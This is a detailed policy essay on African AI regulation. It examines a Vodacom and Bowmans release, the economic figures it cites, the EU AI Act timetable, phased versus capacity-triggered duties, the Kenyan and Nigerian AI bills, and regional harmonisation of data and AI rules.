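Vodacom and Bowmans want public institutions to provide oversight, companies to contribute practical expertise, and civil society to take part, but they give civil society no task in the release. Unver's *Democratic AI governance* starts from the idea that everyone should have a fair and equal opportunity to influence collective decisions, and looks at the EU's AI Act with African democracy in mind. On that view, civil society needs some formal power, such as a right to comment on draft rules or to bring complaints for people who can't afford a lawyer. Civil society groups can also test systems independently. The team that studied hate speech in Ethiopia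 included civil society practitioners as well as academics.

Ayman Essam of Vodacom argues in the release that Africa needs "a meaningful voice in shaping the rules that will govern its AI future". Essam wants regulation that balances protection with innovation and evolves with institutions and technology. Kate Paterson of Bowmans asks for frameworks that are "both practical and adaptable". Paterson thinks African countries can draw on global best practice while basing their rules on local legal, economic and social realities, and that coordinating with each other can help create trusted conditions for investment.

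It is not entirely clear which rules Essam means. African parliaments can already write their own laws, so they mainly lack a voice in rules that others make. The African Union tried to gain such a voice in 2024. Its chairperson at the time, Moussa Faki Mahamat, told ministers that the Continental AI Strategy would serve as an advocacy tool in negotiations over the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that this was the strategy's main aim and that governing AI within Africa was secondary. The results were modest. Governments agreed in the Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, which left hardly any room for a distinct African position.

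### Where the figures come from

The release cites no source for its four figures. Vodacom has named sources before. In 2024, for example, Thekiso credited a forecast of AI-driven growth to the African Union's development agency.

The paper puts the possible gain for African economies at up to $1.5 trillion by 2030 if Africa wins 10% of the world market for AI. Microsoft's *Governing AI in Africa* (January 2024) had already used the same figure, attributing it to "a recent report" and putting it at half the size of the continent's economy.

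The most likely source of the $1.5 trillion figure is *Sizing the Prize*, a 2017 report in which the accountancy firm PwC forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output in 2030. A tenth of that is $1.57 trillion, which rounds to $1.6 trillion, but somebody could easily have cut it to $1.5 trillion. The year also matches, although nothing in the release confirms the source.

If this is the origin, somebody has mistaken PwC's $15.7 trillion for the size of the AI market. The figure is the extra output that economies gain from using AI, through higher productivity and consumer demand. A Kenyan tea exporter that cuts its costs with American software adds to African output without giving Africa any share of the AI market. That market is much smaller: UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, projected in 2025 that it would reach $4.8 trillion in 2033, and a tenth of that is $480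 billion.

The 10% share is also very ambitious. If $1.5 trillion was half of Africa's economy in early 2024, the whole economy was about $3 trillion, or roughly 3% of world output. Adjusting for lower prices in Africa raises that to about 5%. In a little over four years from October 2026, Africa would need to reach a share of the industry two to three times its share of the world economy. It has less than 1% of the industry's data centre capacity, according to the release.

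PwC itself expected much less. Its chart of regional gains, which the Africa Policy Research Institute's *AI in Africa* reproduces, shows a gain of $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of output, for a group made up of Africa, Oceania and Asian markets other than China and the developed economies. The release's figure for Africa alone is larger than PwC's figure for the whole group. In 2025, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that generative AI alone could be worth $61 billion to $103 billion a year to Africa.

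| Basis of the estimate | Amount for Africa |
|---|---|
| The release: 10% of the AI market by 2030 | up to $1.5 trillion |
| A tenth of PwC's global gain in 2030 | $1.57 trillion |
| A tenth of UNCTAD's AI market in 2033 | $480 billion |
| PwC's 5.6% regional gain, applied to a $3 trillion economy | about $170 billion |
| McKinsey: generative AI only, per year | $61–103 billion |

The estimates measure different things, so they can't be averaged. PwC made its forecast five years before ChatGPT, and the global gain could turn out much larger than $15.7 trillion. But a larger total would not by itself give Africa a tenth of it. On present evidence, $1.5 trillion is what Africa would gain if it did extraordinarily well, and governments should not use it as a forecast when they weigh the costs of regulation.

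The population figure matches UN estimates, which give Africa about 19% of the world's people. The data centre figure seems to come from the research firm Xalam Analytics, whose estimate the industry has repeated since about 2021. Africa's share of data centre capacity is about a twentieth of its share of world population, but closer to a third of its share of world output, which suggests that much of the gap reflects low incomes. Data centres also need a lot of capital and cheap, reliable electricity, which AI laws will not provide.

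The last figure is a count of more than 5,900 companies "with a declared specialism in AI" operating in Africa. Deloitte's *AI for Inclusive Development in Africa* gives an earlier count of 2,400. Some of the increase is surely real, but companies declare their own specialisms, and many have had good reason to add AI to their descriptions since 2022. The count may also include foreign firms with an African office. If the growth is real, it happened while most African countries had no AI law, so the lack of one can't have been a decisive obstacle for these companies.

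### Do imported rules fit badly?

Vodacom and Bowmans accept that foreign rules offer lessons, but their case for African rules depends on the premise that foreign ones fit African conditions poorly. There is good evidence that African governments copy foreign rules. Ethiopia's draft AI law follows the EU's risk-based approach, with a list of prohibited systems and criminal penalties, and Kenya's bill similarly sorts AI by risk. George Ogoh, Damien Eke and Bernd Stahl studied AI policy in six North African countries and found it increasingly aligned with that of Europe and North America. Jake Effoduh calls the wider pattern "normative mimicry". Yilma and Wodajo, who introduce both studies, add that much of the African Union's own strategy seems to follow Western policy documents. The strategy's drafters took part in a dialogue to share best practices, hosted by the OECD, a group of mostly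 rich countries, four months before the strategy was adopted.

The African Union's strategy also recommends foreign models to its members. It names the EU's AI Act, the Canadian AI and Data Act and the UK's AI regulation as examples of emerging best practice, although Canada never enacted its bill and the UK had no formal AI regulation. Paterson's advice to combine global best practice with local realities is therefore close to what the continent's governments already say they are doing, though they tend to be better at adopting global practice than at accounting for local realities. Not all the borrowing comes from Europe. South Africa's Draft Policy has the same six principles, in the same order, that Microsoft publishes for its own AI products.

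The claim that copying makes laws fail is much harder to support. Yilma and Mutung'u rely mainly on data protection, where many African countries passed laws that drew on European models, then never set up the oversight body or gave it too little money to enforce anything. Yilma and Mutung'u suggest that "perhaps" the poor fit explains the poor enforcement. Techpoint Africa also criticizes copied policies, using Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation as an example. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2025) complains more broadly that governments are adopting AI measures without considering whether they are feasible or suit local contexts.

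But a regulator without staff can't enforce a home-grown law either. African states negotiated their own treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, and adopted it in 2014. Yilma and Wodajo say that member states then avoided ratifying it for ten years and instead passed national laws modelled on European ones. They blame the treaty's very brief treatment of three large subjects, so African authorship did not guarantee a usable text.

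A case from Kenya also suggests that bad fit is not the only problem. Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska examined Worldcoin, a company that collected biometric data from Kenyans for a digital identity scheme, and identified several breaches of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019. The Act was clear enough to identify the breaches but difficult to enforce, particularly over how the company processed and deleted the data.

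The premise is stronger where a foreign rule assumes an institution that the importing country doesn't have. EU law requires national AI authorities to be independent and impartial. Under Ethiopian law, the state's AI Institute develops and markets AI products, helps the police with AI-enabled crime and regulates private AI research. The draft AI law defines its regulatory powers. If Ethiopia adopted a European risk classification, the Institute could decide how strictly to treat its own competitors. Ethiopia would first have to separate the regulator from the business, because more money would not remove this conflict of interest.

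The evidence supports the premise that foreign rules can fit badly when they rely on independent regulators, complete official data or consumers who know their rights, but Vodacom and Bowmans need a broader one. Legislators should check for each of these conditions before copying a clause. The risk of a bad fit is a reason to adapt European law carefully, but a weak reason to start afresh, and it doesn't show whether the adapted version should be lighter.

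Yilma and Mutung'u share the concern about local realities but reach a stricter conclusion than Vodacom and Bowmans. They don't regard the EU's approach as "inherently problematic" and have no doubt that Africa needs AI legislation, but they want governments to first establish how companies and public services use AI, who controls the data and who bears the harm. Until then, they would seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare. Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI in screening for tuberculosis and cervical cancer. Where there are too few specialists to read the scans, a moratorium would mean that some patients wait longer for a diagnosis or never get one.

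## What phased regulation means and what it depends on

Phased regulation usually lets companies use AI from the start and introduces duties in steps, whereas a moratorium makes companies wait until the rules are ready. The EU's AI Act sets a date for each set of duties. South Africa's Draft Policy would have dealt with the most dangerous uses first and milder ones later. In the release that Gibson published, Ayman Essam of Vodacom wants regulation to "evolve alongside institutional capacity and technological development", so duties would grow as regulators became able to enforce them. The release contains no list of phases, no dates and no test of when a country is ready for the next step.

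| | What starts the next step | Who decides | What protects people until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A date in the law | The European Parliament and the Council, which can amend the law | Duties already in effect, plus data protection and discrimination law |
| Draft Policy | A new financial year | The department, with parliament or a regulator for anything binding | South Africa's existing laws |
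| The release | Growth in regulators' capacity, or a change in technology | Not specified | Existing laws, where a country has them |

### The EU's timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans uses that lawmakers consider unacceptable, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses are legal but must meet strict requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. They include stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as parts of products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and minimal-risk ones such as spam filters face almost no requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT.

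The main dates, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses; a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules; enforcement of the rules in effect so far |
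| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; transparency rules for older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The last two dates come from an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the original ones. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start, and delayed those duties by 16 months. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to govern AI and check systems. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, had missed their 2025 deadline. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but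 the European Commission considers them "decisive for legal certainty", because they set out what companies need to do and what authorities need to check.

The member states had also fallen behind. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), shows that about a year after the deadline for naming authorities, only eight of the 27 countries had notified the Commission of their central contact point, three of them provisionally. Some of the world's richest governments lacked enough institutional capacity, which is good evidence for Essam's premise that rules depend on it.

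The Commission had proposed something close to a capacity trigger. According to the consultancy Software Improvement Group, the high-risk duties would have started after the Commission formally confirmed that the standards were ready, with a backstop date in case of further delay. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, instead made the Commission's backstop dates the fixed start dates, even if the standards are unfinished. This gave companies certainty but removed the public's chance of an earlier start. Another postponement would require another law, which politicians would have to defend in public.

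### South Africa's three-year plan

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies organised its stages by financial year, which in South Africa runs from April to March. In 2025/26 it would finalise the policy and publish draft requirements for unacceptable uses. In 2026/27 it would put the key requirements for high-risk uses into effect and publish drafts for medium- and low-risk uses. The rest would follow in 2027/28. Bowmans, which co-wrote the paper, outlined these stages for its clients in April 2026, so it already knew of a local model of phasing.

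The plan was already out of date when the department published the draft for comment, because its first year had ended ten days earlier, on 31 March 2026. Fasken gave clients a later, more plausible timetable, with a final policy by March 2027 and supporting regulatory frameworks from 2027/28.

The department also set no year for bans on unacceptable uses to take effect, only a year for publishing drafts, though it did set one for high-risk requirements. Banks could therefore have had binding duties for their loan software before the state banned any use of AI. This was probably an oversight, since the department said it wanted to meet the most pressing needs immediately.

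The order of the institutional work was harder to fix, because the department would only start designing and funding its new bodies in 2026/27, the year the high-risk requirements were to take effect. Existing regulators might have covered the first months, but companies would have had duties before the proposed AI Regulatory Authority had an office or a budget. Essam's idea of matching rules to capacity is a sensible response to such a plan.

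### When would a duty reach hiring software?

An employer in the EU that uses software to rank CVs and score video interviews took on its first duty under the AI Act in February 2025, when it had to make sure that the staff running the software understood AI well enough. The EU softened this duty in July 2026, and the employer now only has to support those staff in learning about AI. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned emotion recognition at work, including in job interviews, except for medical or safety reasons, so the software may not score applicants on how nervous they look.

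Most of the duties that would help applicants come much later. National Law Review lists employment among the uses whose high-risk duties moved to 2 December 2027. From then on, the software's maker must check its data for bias, and the employer must have a competent person oversee the system and must tell applicants that it uses it. But the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before that date, unless the maker later changes the design significantly. A company that buys its hiring software in November 2027 could therefore avoid most of these duties for years, though public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

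The department never defined its risk classes, so a South African employer would have had to guess which one it fell into. If hiring counted as high-risk, the original plan would have created a duty for the employer by March 2027. But the redraft is only due to reach Cabinet by that month. If the department keeps the same sequence and treats 2027/28 as its first year, the high-risk requirements will start between April 2028 and March 2029. They would then start at least four months after the EU's, and would apply only if parliament or a regulator had made them binding by then.

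South African job applicants have some protection until then. The Employment Equity Act of 1998 forbids unfair discrimination against them and prohibits psychological tests and similar assessments unless they are scientifically valid, reliable and free of bias. Software that scores personality from a video interview might well count as such an assessment, in which case the Act already applies to it. But violations are hard to detect. Applicants who don't know that a machine rejected them have little reason to complain, and those who suspect it usually can't get the data to prove bias.

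Under the approach in the release, nobody could tell the employer when its duties would begin. They could start before the EU's if the labour authorities hired AI specialists in 2027, but might never start if the authorities hired none. Existing law would matter even more in the meantime, and applicants in a country without a working data protection authority would have less of it to rely on.

### The case for waiting until regulators are ready

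An unenforced duty is worse than none because it puts careful companies at a disadvantage. For example, one recruitment firm might pay for bias tests while its competitor signs a form and skips them. Without inspections, the competitor can charge less and win the contract. Yilma and Mutung'u found that many African privacy laws already have this problem because there is no properly funded authority to enforce them.

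Regulators need skills as well as money. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, Plantinga and co-authors argue that policymakers need governance skills specific to each field, and that people from different disciplines have to work together. An inspector who can check whether a bank stores customer data securely may not be able to tell whether its credit model treats market traders unfairly. Readiness also differs between sectors. A central bank that has supervised statistical models for years could be ready for AI rules long before a labour inspectorate, so each regulator's capacity should be judged separately. South Africa's earlier plan to use several sectoral regulators would suit this better than a single start date for the whole country.

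The costs for small firms are another reason for caution. Suppose a bias audit costs any company R400,000. A bank that screens 100,000 applicants a year pays R4 per applicant, while a startup that screens 1,000 pays R400. Delaying the audit requirement would spare the startup this cost, but it would also spare the bank, which can easily afford it. The EU combined its postponement with relief based on company size. It had already let small and medium-sized firms use simpler technical documentation, and in 2026 it extended this to companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million. An African version would need a much lower threshold, or it would cover nearly every local company.

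Delaying regulation would also save Vodacom money, because the company runs lending and payment services in several countries and the EU lists credit assessment as high-risk. This doesn't mean Vodacom is arguing in bad faith. Large companies can often comply with regulation more easily than their smaller competitors, so Vodacom might gain an advantage if strict rules came early.

Governments that wait can also learn from mistakes in early rules. A country that had copied the EU's 2024 AI Act word for word would have copied its problems too. The EU found that the Act's unclear definition of a safety component risked classing too many systems as high-risk. The original duty to ensure that staff understood AI had burdened small firms in particular. In May 2026, a Commission review identified a possible gap in the Act's bans concerning AI-generated sexual images of children and non-consenting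 adults.

But the EU learned most of it by putting rules into practice. The Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, and they became law about eight months later. Few African governments could count on amending a law that quickly, so they would do better to put technical details in regulations that an agency can revise than in statutes.

Regulatory sandboxes let officials learn without postponing duties for everyone, but the EU's own sandboxes are running late. The Commission expects each member state to have one by 2 August 2027, and FPF gives the same date. That would leave companies only four months to test anything before the duties for hiring software begin on 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* has the sandboxes due on the same day the duties begin.

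### What can go wrong during the wait

Under a capacity trigger, duties start only once the regulator has enough capacity, so a government can keep its own law from taking effect by underfunding the regulator. If the regulator needs 20 specialists before the duties can start and the finance ministry pays for only ten, the ministry has postponed the law without a vote, and perhaps without anybody noticing. Companies that dislike the duties also have a reason to lobby against the regulator's budget. With a fixed start date, an underfunded regulator becomes more embarrassing for the government as the deadline approaches.

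Privacy law offers a rough comparison of the two methods. South Africa's parliament passed POPIA in 2013, but the government delayed most of the law's duties while it set up the Information Regulator, whose first members took office in December 2016. Companies had no enforceable duty to comply until July 2021. The regulator issued its first fine, R5 million against the justice department, in July 2023. Kenya's Data Protection Act took effect in November 2019, a year before the country had a data commissioner. The commissioner's office issued its first fine about three years after the law took effect, and in 2023 it fined a digital lender that had used people's contact details to send them threatening messages.

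South Africa took almost ten years to go from passing its data protection law to issuing its first fine, while Kenya took about three. Two countries are too few to settle the question, and Kenya started later, when it could learn from Europe's GDPR. The Worldcoin case also showed that Kenya still had a lot of trouble with enforcement. But the long wait clearly did not give South Africans an effective regulator sooner. Kenya's commissioner had a law to enforce from the first day in office and could gain experience by handling complaints.

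South Africa's delay in bringing POPIA fully into force harmed people. In October 2017 a researcher found a file on an open web server with the identity numbers of more than 60 million South Africans, living and dead. The Information Regulator already existed, but it could not punish the leak because the relevant sections of POPIA were not yet in force. AI could do similar harm without any single event to reveal it. If hiring software wrongly rejects 2% of the 500,000 applicants it screens each year, it will wrongly reject 30,000 during a three-year delay in regulation, and most of them will never find out.

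Companies may also come to depend on AI systems before the duties take effect. An employer may already have dismissed its recruiters, built its databases around one supplier's scores and signed a five-year contract. Each of these makes a strict rule more expensive to follow and gives the employer a better argument for another delay or an exemption. The EU's exception for older systems is a concession to this problem, and it gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline.

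Essam's second condition can make matters worse, because technology and capacity may require different timing. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes spread quickly and needed a fast ban, even in countries whose regulators had no AI staff. If rules are supposed to follow both technology and capacity, somebody has to decide which matters more in such cases. Essam also promises that phasing will "help create certainty". A company deciding whether to invest in hiring software would get more certainty from the EU's dates, even after the postponement, than from an open-ended promise to regulate when institutions are ready.

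### Combining capacity with a deadline

The Commission's abandoned proposal, which paired a test of readiness with a final date, suggests how Vodacom's idea could work. An African law could do the same with a test that outsiders can check. For example, it could require the labour regulator to employ ten trained inspectors and publish a method for testing hiring software, and an auditor-general or a parliamentary committee could confirm that it had done so. The duty to test for bias would then start six months later, or on 1 January 2030 at the latest. This would let the duty start early if the regulator was ready, which the EU's fixed dates don't allow.

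Many duties don't need to wait for that test. An employer can tell applicants today that software ranks them, and keep the scores for three years, without any specialist at the regulator. Courts and prosecutors can enforce a ban on fake nudes with the staff they have. Bias testing and outside audits need experts, so they could come later, and the new inspectors could then examine the records from the first years. If it turned out in 2029 that a system had rejected women at twice the rate of equally qualified men since 2027, those women could at least find out and claim compensation under discrimination law.

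## Common rules across African countries

A timetable for one country does little for a company that answers to eight governments, each with its own dates and definitions, so Vodacom and Bowmans want African countries to share principles, terminology and risk classifications for AI. Each country would keep some flexibility for local circumstances. In the release Gibson published, they suggest that regional economic communities, the blocs of states that the African Union recognises, could help develop interoperable systems, move data across borders and link digital markets. If their systems were interoperable, meaning each could use what the other produces, a Tanzanian lender could, for example, check a Kenyan customer's digital identity.

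Shared principles would be the easiest to agree on, since African states already agreed to much the same list at UNESCO. Definitions are harder, because the meaning of "deployer" or "high-risk system" determines who has to obey the law. Risk classes are harder still, because they determine who has to pay for audits.

It is unclear from the release how far countries could depart from the common rules. Suppose Kenya could move credit scoring from high risk to limited risk because so many Kenyans rely on mobile loans. A lender operating in several countries would still have to check each country's list, so the common classification would save it little work. If Kenya could not make this change, its parliament would have given up the power to decide how credit scoring is classified.

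### Kenya's AI bill

Kenyan senator Karen Nyamu proposed one of the continent's most detailed AI bills in February 2026. Earlier that month, the High Court had issued an order on an urgent petition, according to iAfrica. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality.

Nyamu proposed an independent AI Commissioner who could inspect premises, summon witnesses and impose fines. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) lists four risk classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The names resemble those of the EU's classes, but the contents differ. Nyamu's high-risk class covers systems used in whole sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance and employment. The EU instead lists particular uses, which include credit assessment but exclude the detection of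 financial fraud. An app that recommends fertiliser to farmers could be high-risk in Kenya and minimal-risk in the EU. African governments could all adopt four classes with the same names and still disagree about how to classify most products.

Providers and deployers would have to assess a high-risk system's risks and effects on human rights before using it. They would also have to keep records of data and performance for at least five years, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). A qualified person would need to be able to override critical decisions.

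Other duties were too vague to follow. Designers and deployers would have had to ensure that AI systems "enhance rather than replace human capabilities", although lenders often buy scoring software to replace the work of loan officers. The minister would have explained this duty later in regulations, which would also have set detailed criteria for each risk class and covered "localization". That term could mean adapting AI to Kenyan conditions or keeping its data in Kenya, and the second would restrict the data flows that Vodacom and Bowmans want.

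The Kenyan bill's definitions show why shared terms matter. According to the Kenyan law firm Oraro, the bill defines a "user" as anyone who interacts with an AI system or is affected by it, so a person refused a loan by software would count. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the same word for the company running the system, which the final Act calls a deployer. Oraro also wanted the Kenyan bill to protect companies as well as people. South Africa's POPIA already does this for personal data, so the change would have brought Kenya closer to South Africa and further from the EU.

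For the most serious offences, courts could impose a fine of up to 5 million shillings (a little under $40,000), two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of an offence and did not take proper care to prevent it would also be guilty. Such a fine might put a startup out of business but would have little effect on Safaricom, so the threat of prison for directors would matter far more to large companies.

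In October the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that the committee thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector. Ngugi agrees that most Kenyan AI firms are startups with thin margins, but points out that rejecting the bill leaves a gap. The committee could have addressed much of its concern by linking fines to revenue and giving small firms simpler duties.

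A Kenyan Senate committee has recommended that the Senate not proceed with the AI bill and that AI legislation wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (4 December 2026). The government had opened a public consultation on that policy in July, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. The recommendation does not end the bill, and the parliamentary tracker Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* lists it at second reading with no recorded vote. However, the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form.

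### Nigeria, Egypt and other markets

Nigeria is not one of Vodacom's eight markets, but a continental scheme would mean little without Africa's most populous country. Its National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill deals largely with electronic transactions and digital public services, but it also contains the licences, audits and annual impact assessments for high-risk AI that TechCabal described. Press accounts in early 2026 put the maximum fine at 10 million naira or 2% of an AI provider's revenue in Nigeria. On 9 July, THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) suggested that the bill was nearly finished. The text can still change at that stage, so companies should plan around the version the president signs.

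| | Kenya's bill | Nigeria's bill | South Africa's Draft Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | AI Commissioner | Regulators with power to license and audit | AI Regulatory Authority and existing regulators |
| Risk classes | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal | Stricter rules for high-risk uses | Unacceptable, high, medium, low |
| Is finance high-risk? | Yes, as a sector | Yes, as a priority area | Credit scoring is |
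| Main duties for high-risk AI | Assessments before use, records, human override | Licence, audits, annual assessment | Explanation, human oversight, perhaps a licence |
| Maximum penalty | 5 million shillings and two years in prison | 10 million naira or 2% of Nigerian revenue | None set |
| Latest news | Committee advised dropping it, December 2026 | "Ready in weeks", July 2026 | Withdrawn, April 2026 |

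All three governments would treat credit scoring as high-risk, so they could probably agree to put it on a common list. They differ more over what lenders should have to do as a result. A Nigerian lender would need permission before using its system, while a Kenyan lender would assess its own system and be accountable for it afterwards.

In most of Vodacom's other markets, the binding rules on AI come from laws about data and finance. Egypt passed a data protection law in 2020 that requires a licence to send personal data abroad, but it issued the regulations needed to apply the law only in November 2025 and gave companies another year to comply. Tanzania's Personal Data Protection Act took effect in 2023 and covers automated decisions. Ethiopia, where Safaricom runs a network, has a data protection law and a draft AI law. Lesotho passed a data protection act in 2011 but still had no commission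 to enforce it ten years later.

### One credit model in three countries

A mobile-money lender based in Johannesburg might use a single model to score loan applicants in South Africa, Kenya and Tanzania. The model would base scores on airtime purchases, mobile-money payments and past repayments, and refuse applicants below a certain score without human review. This would raise legal questions in all three countries, even without AI laws.

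| | South Africa | Kenya | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by software alone | Lender must let the applicant contest it and explain enough of the logic to do so | Lender must tell the applicant in writing and reconsider on request | Applicant can object beforehand; lender must disclose the automation and reconsider on request |
| Sending data to Johannesburg | No transfer abroad | Lender must show that the data will be safe there | Lender needs a permit from the data protection commission |
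| Maximum administrative fine | R10 million | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | 100 million shillings |

POPIA generally forbids decisions based solely on an automated profile of someone's creditworthiness, but makes an exception for contracts. A lender can rely on software alone to grant the loan an applicant asked for, but if it refuses the loan this way, it must offer the safeguards in the table. South Africa's National Credit Act also entitles applicants to the main reason for a refusal if they ask for it. Baker McKenzie adds that South African financial firms must also consider prudential standards and conduct rules when they use AI.

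In Kenya, the lender must tell applicants about the automation whether or not they get the loan. It therefore needs a different message for Kenyan customers and a process for reconsidering their cases with a human involved. It must also assess the effects on privacy before it starts. In Tanzania, it must let customers opt out of automated decisions in advance, so it needs staff who can score an application without the model.

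The lender has to file separate paperwork with three data protection authorities. It must also satisfy the financial regulators, including the Bank of Tanzania, which has issued an order on data centres. It could avoid many of the cross-border transfers by running a copy of the model in each country and keeping customers' records there. But its engineers couldn't easily pool the records to retrain the model, so the model might improve more slowly, especially in the smallest market.

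Common definitions could save the lender time by letting it use one technical file in all three countries. Suppose its staff need 60 working days to write a file on the model, 40 days to test the model in each country and 20 days for each country's filings. The total would be 360 days if each regulator required its own file, and 240 if all three accepted the same one. The actual saving would probably be less than a third, because a sensible company would reuse much of the first file anyway.

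Testing would still take 120 days, and it should. Vodacom closed its M-Pesa service in South Africa in 2016, while in Kenya M-Pesa is part of daily life. An empty mobile-money history might mean that a Kenyan applicant is new to the service, but that a South African applicant uses a bank. A model that treats these histories alike will make mistakes, regardless of the legal term for the person running it.

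Common terms would help more with disputes over meaning. All three countries' laws cover decisions made "solely" by automated means. The lender might add a clerk who spends ten seconds confirming each refusal, then argue that the rules no longer apply. A regulator in Nairobi could accept this argument while one in Dodoma rejects it, despite the identical wording. The EU's top court settled a similar question in 2023, when it held that a credit agency makes an automated decision if it calculates a score that the lender draws strongly on. African countries would need joint guidance or a regional court with authority over the question to get the same consistency.

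Monyango argues in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that institutions, not algorithms, must remain accountable for lending and other financial decisions. This accountability rule would be easier to standardise because it doesn't depend on local data or on how a country organises its regulators.

### What regional communities can do

Vodacom has included regional bodies in its case for common rules since its 2022 data paper. According to a March article in TechAfrica News (2026), SADC, ECOWAS and the African Union also have a critical role in harmonising rules, though the article mainly concerned telecoms.

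However, no single regional community covers all of Vodacom's markets. SADC includes South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Tanzania and the DRC. Egypt, Kenya, Ethiopia and the DRC belong to COMESA, the common market for eastern and southern Africa. Kenya, Tanzania and the DRC are also in the East African Community (EAC). For the lender in the example, no bloc includes both South Africa and Kenya. The DRC has the opposite problem because it belongs to three blocs, which could each give it a different AI risk classification.

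The three blocs have at least worked together before. Their joint free trade area took effect in July 2024 among the countries that had ratified it, and agreeing on a common list of AI terms would be a much smaller task.

The quickest way to create common rules is a model law, such as the one SADC adopted for data protection in 2013. Tanzania and Eswatini did not pass data protection laws until 2022, and South Africa had already written POPIA separately. A model law gives drafters a useful starting text, but each parliament can change the definitions it was meant to standardise.

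Binding regional acts are stronger in theory than non-binding ones. In 2010 ECOWAS, the West African bloc, adopted a binding act on personal data that required every member to pass a data protection law and set up an authority. Nigeria, its largest member, didn't pass a full data protection act until 2023. The 13-year delay suggests that a binding regional rule needs somebody to enforce it against governments as well as companies. A bloc's membership can also change, as it did when Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025.

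Under mutual recognition, countries keep separate laws but accept some of each other's checks. African medicines regulators offer a good precedent. In 2013, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began jointly assessing applications for new medicines, in a scheme that later expanded to other SADC countries. Assessors share the scientific work, and each country still decides whether to license the medicine. AI regulators could share the review of a technical file in the same way. The lender would explain its model once, and each regulator would examine the results for its own population.

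Common rules would also help regulators that can't afford many specialists, because they could share staff. Suppose five SADC countries each need ten people to inspect credit models but can afford only three. Together they would have 15, enough for one full team of ten and five local staff. Vodacom and Bowmans want duties to grow with institutional capacity, and sharing staff might be the cheapest way to increase it.

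Common rules could start with regulatory sandboxes. Mozambique's central bank opened one for financial technology in 2018, and South Africa's financial regulators followed in 2020. In a joint SADC sandbox, the lender might test its model on 5,000 volunteers in each country for six months. Regulators would use the same measures of accuracy and bias, and could see whether a problem came from the model or from local data. They would also have to agree in advance who compensates a customer harmed during the test and whether the data may cross the border, or the lender would in effect be running two separate national trials.

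Under Kenya's bill, the commissioner would have cooperated with regional bodies and run the country's AI sandboxes. If Kenya's next bill drops the commissioner, the government will need to give that work to someone else.

### The slow start of the Malabo Convention

The main reason to doubt that Vodacom's proposal for common rules would work is the African Union's attempt at common digital rules. Member states adopted the Malabo Convention in June 2014, but it did not take effect until June 2023, after Mauritania supplied the last of the 15 ratifications it needed. Mozambique was among the 15, but South Africa, Kenya, Tanzania, Egypt and Nigeria, the countries that matter most to Vodacom's proposal, were not.

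If states adopted a treaty on AI risk classes in 2027, at the same pace it would take effect in 2036. Many of the systems it listed would be obsolete by then, and it would omit their replacements.

The convention protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates them, much as the laws in the lender's three countries do. Its test for data transfers applies only to countries outside the African Union, which should make transfers between members easier. Easier transfers would be more useful to the lender than a common definition of AI.

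Kenya was not one of those first 15 states, but under its 2021 data protection regulations, a country that has ratified the convention counts as having appropriate safeguards for Kenyan data. The lender could therefore send Kenyan records to Mozambique more easily than to South Africa, although South Africa has the older data protection law and probably the better-equipped regulator. A Kenyan official can easily check whether a country has ratified the convention, but ratification is poor evidence that anyone will protect the data.

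The range of subjects covered probably explains some of the delay. Governments had to accept rules on electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime together, so doubts about one part were a reason to put off the whole. An agreement on AI could be much narrower. It might contain ten definitions and an annex of high-risk uses, which regulators could revise every two years. Any group of countries could adopt it in their own laws without waiting for the rest.

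More recently, the African Union has pursued common rules through trade. In February 2024 its leaders adopted a protocol on digital trade under the continental free trade area, and a year later they added annexes on subjects such as cross-border data transfers and emerging technologies. The protocol needs 22 ratifications to take effect. Governments may have a stronger reason to ratify it than they had with the Malabo Convention, because companies that want access to new markets can lobby for it. But the trade agreement treats restrictions on data mainly as barriers that governments must justify, so human rights could receive less attention than Vodacom and Bowmans want.

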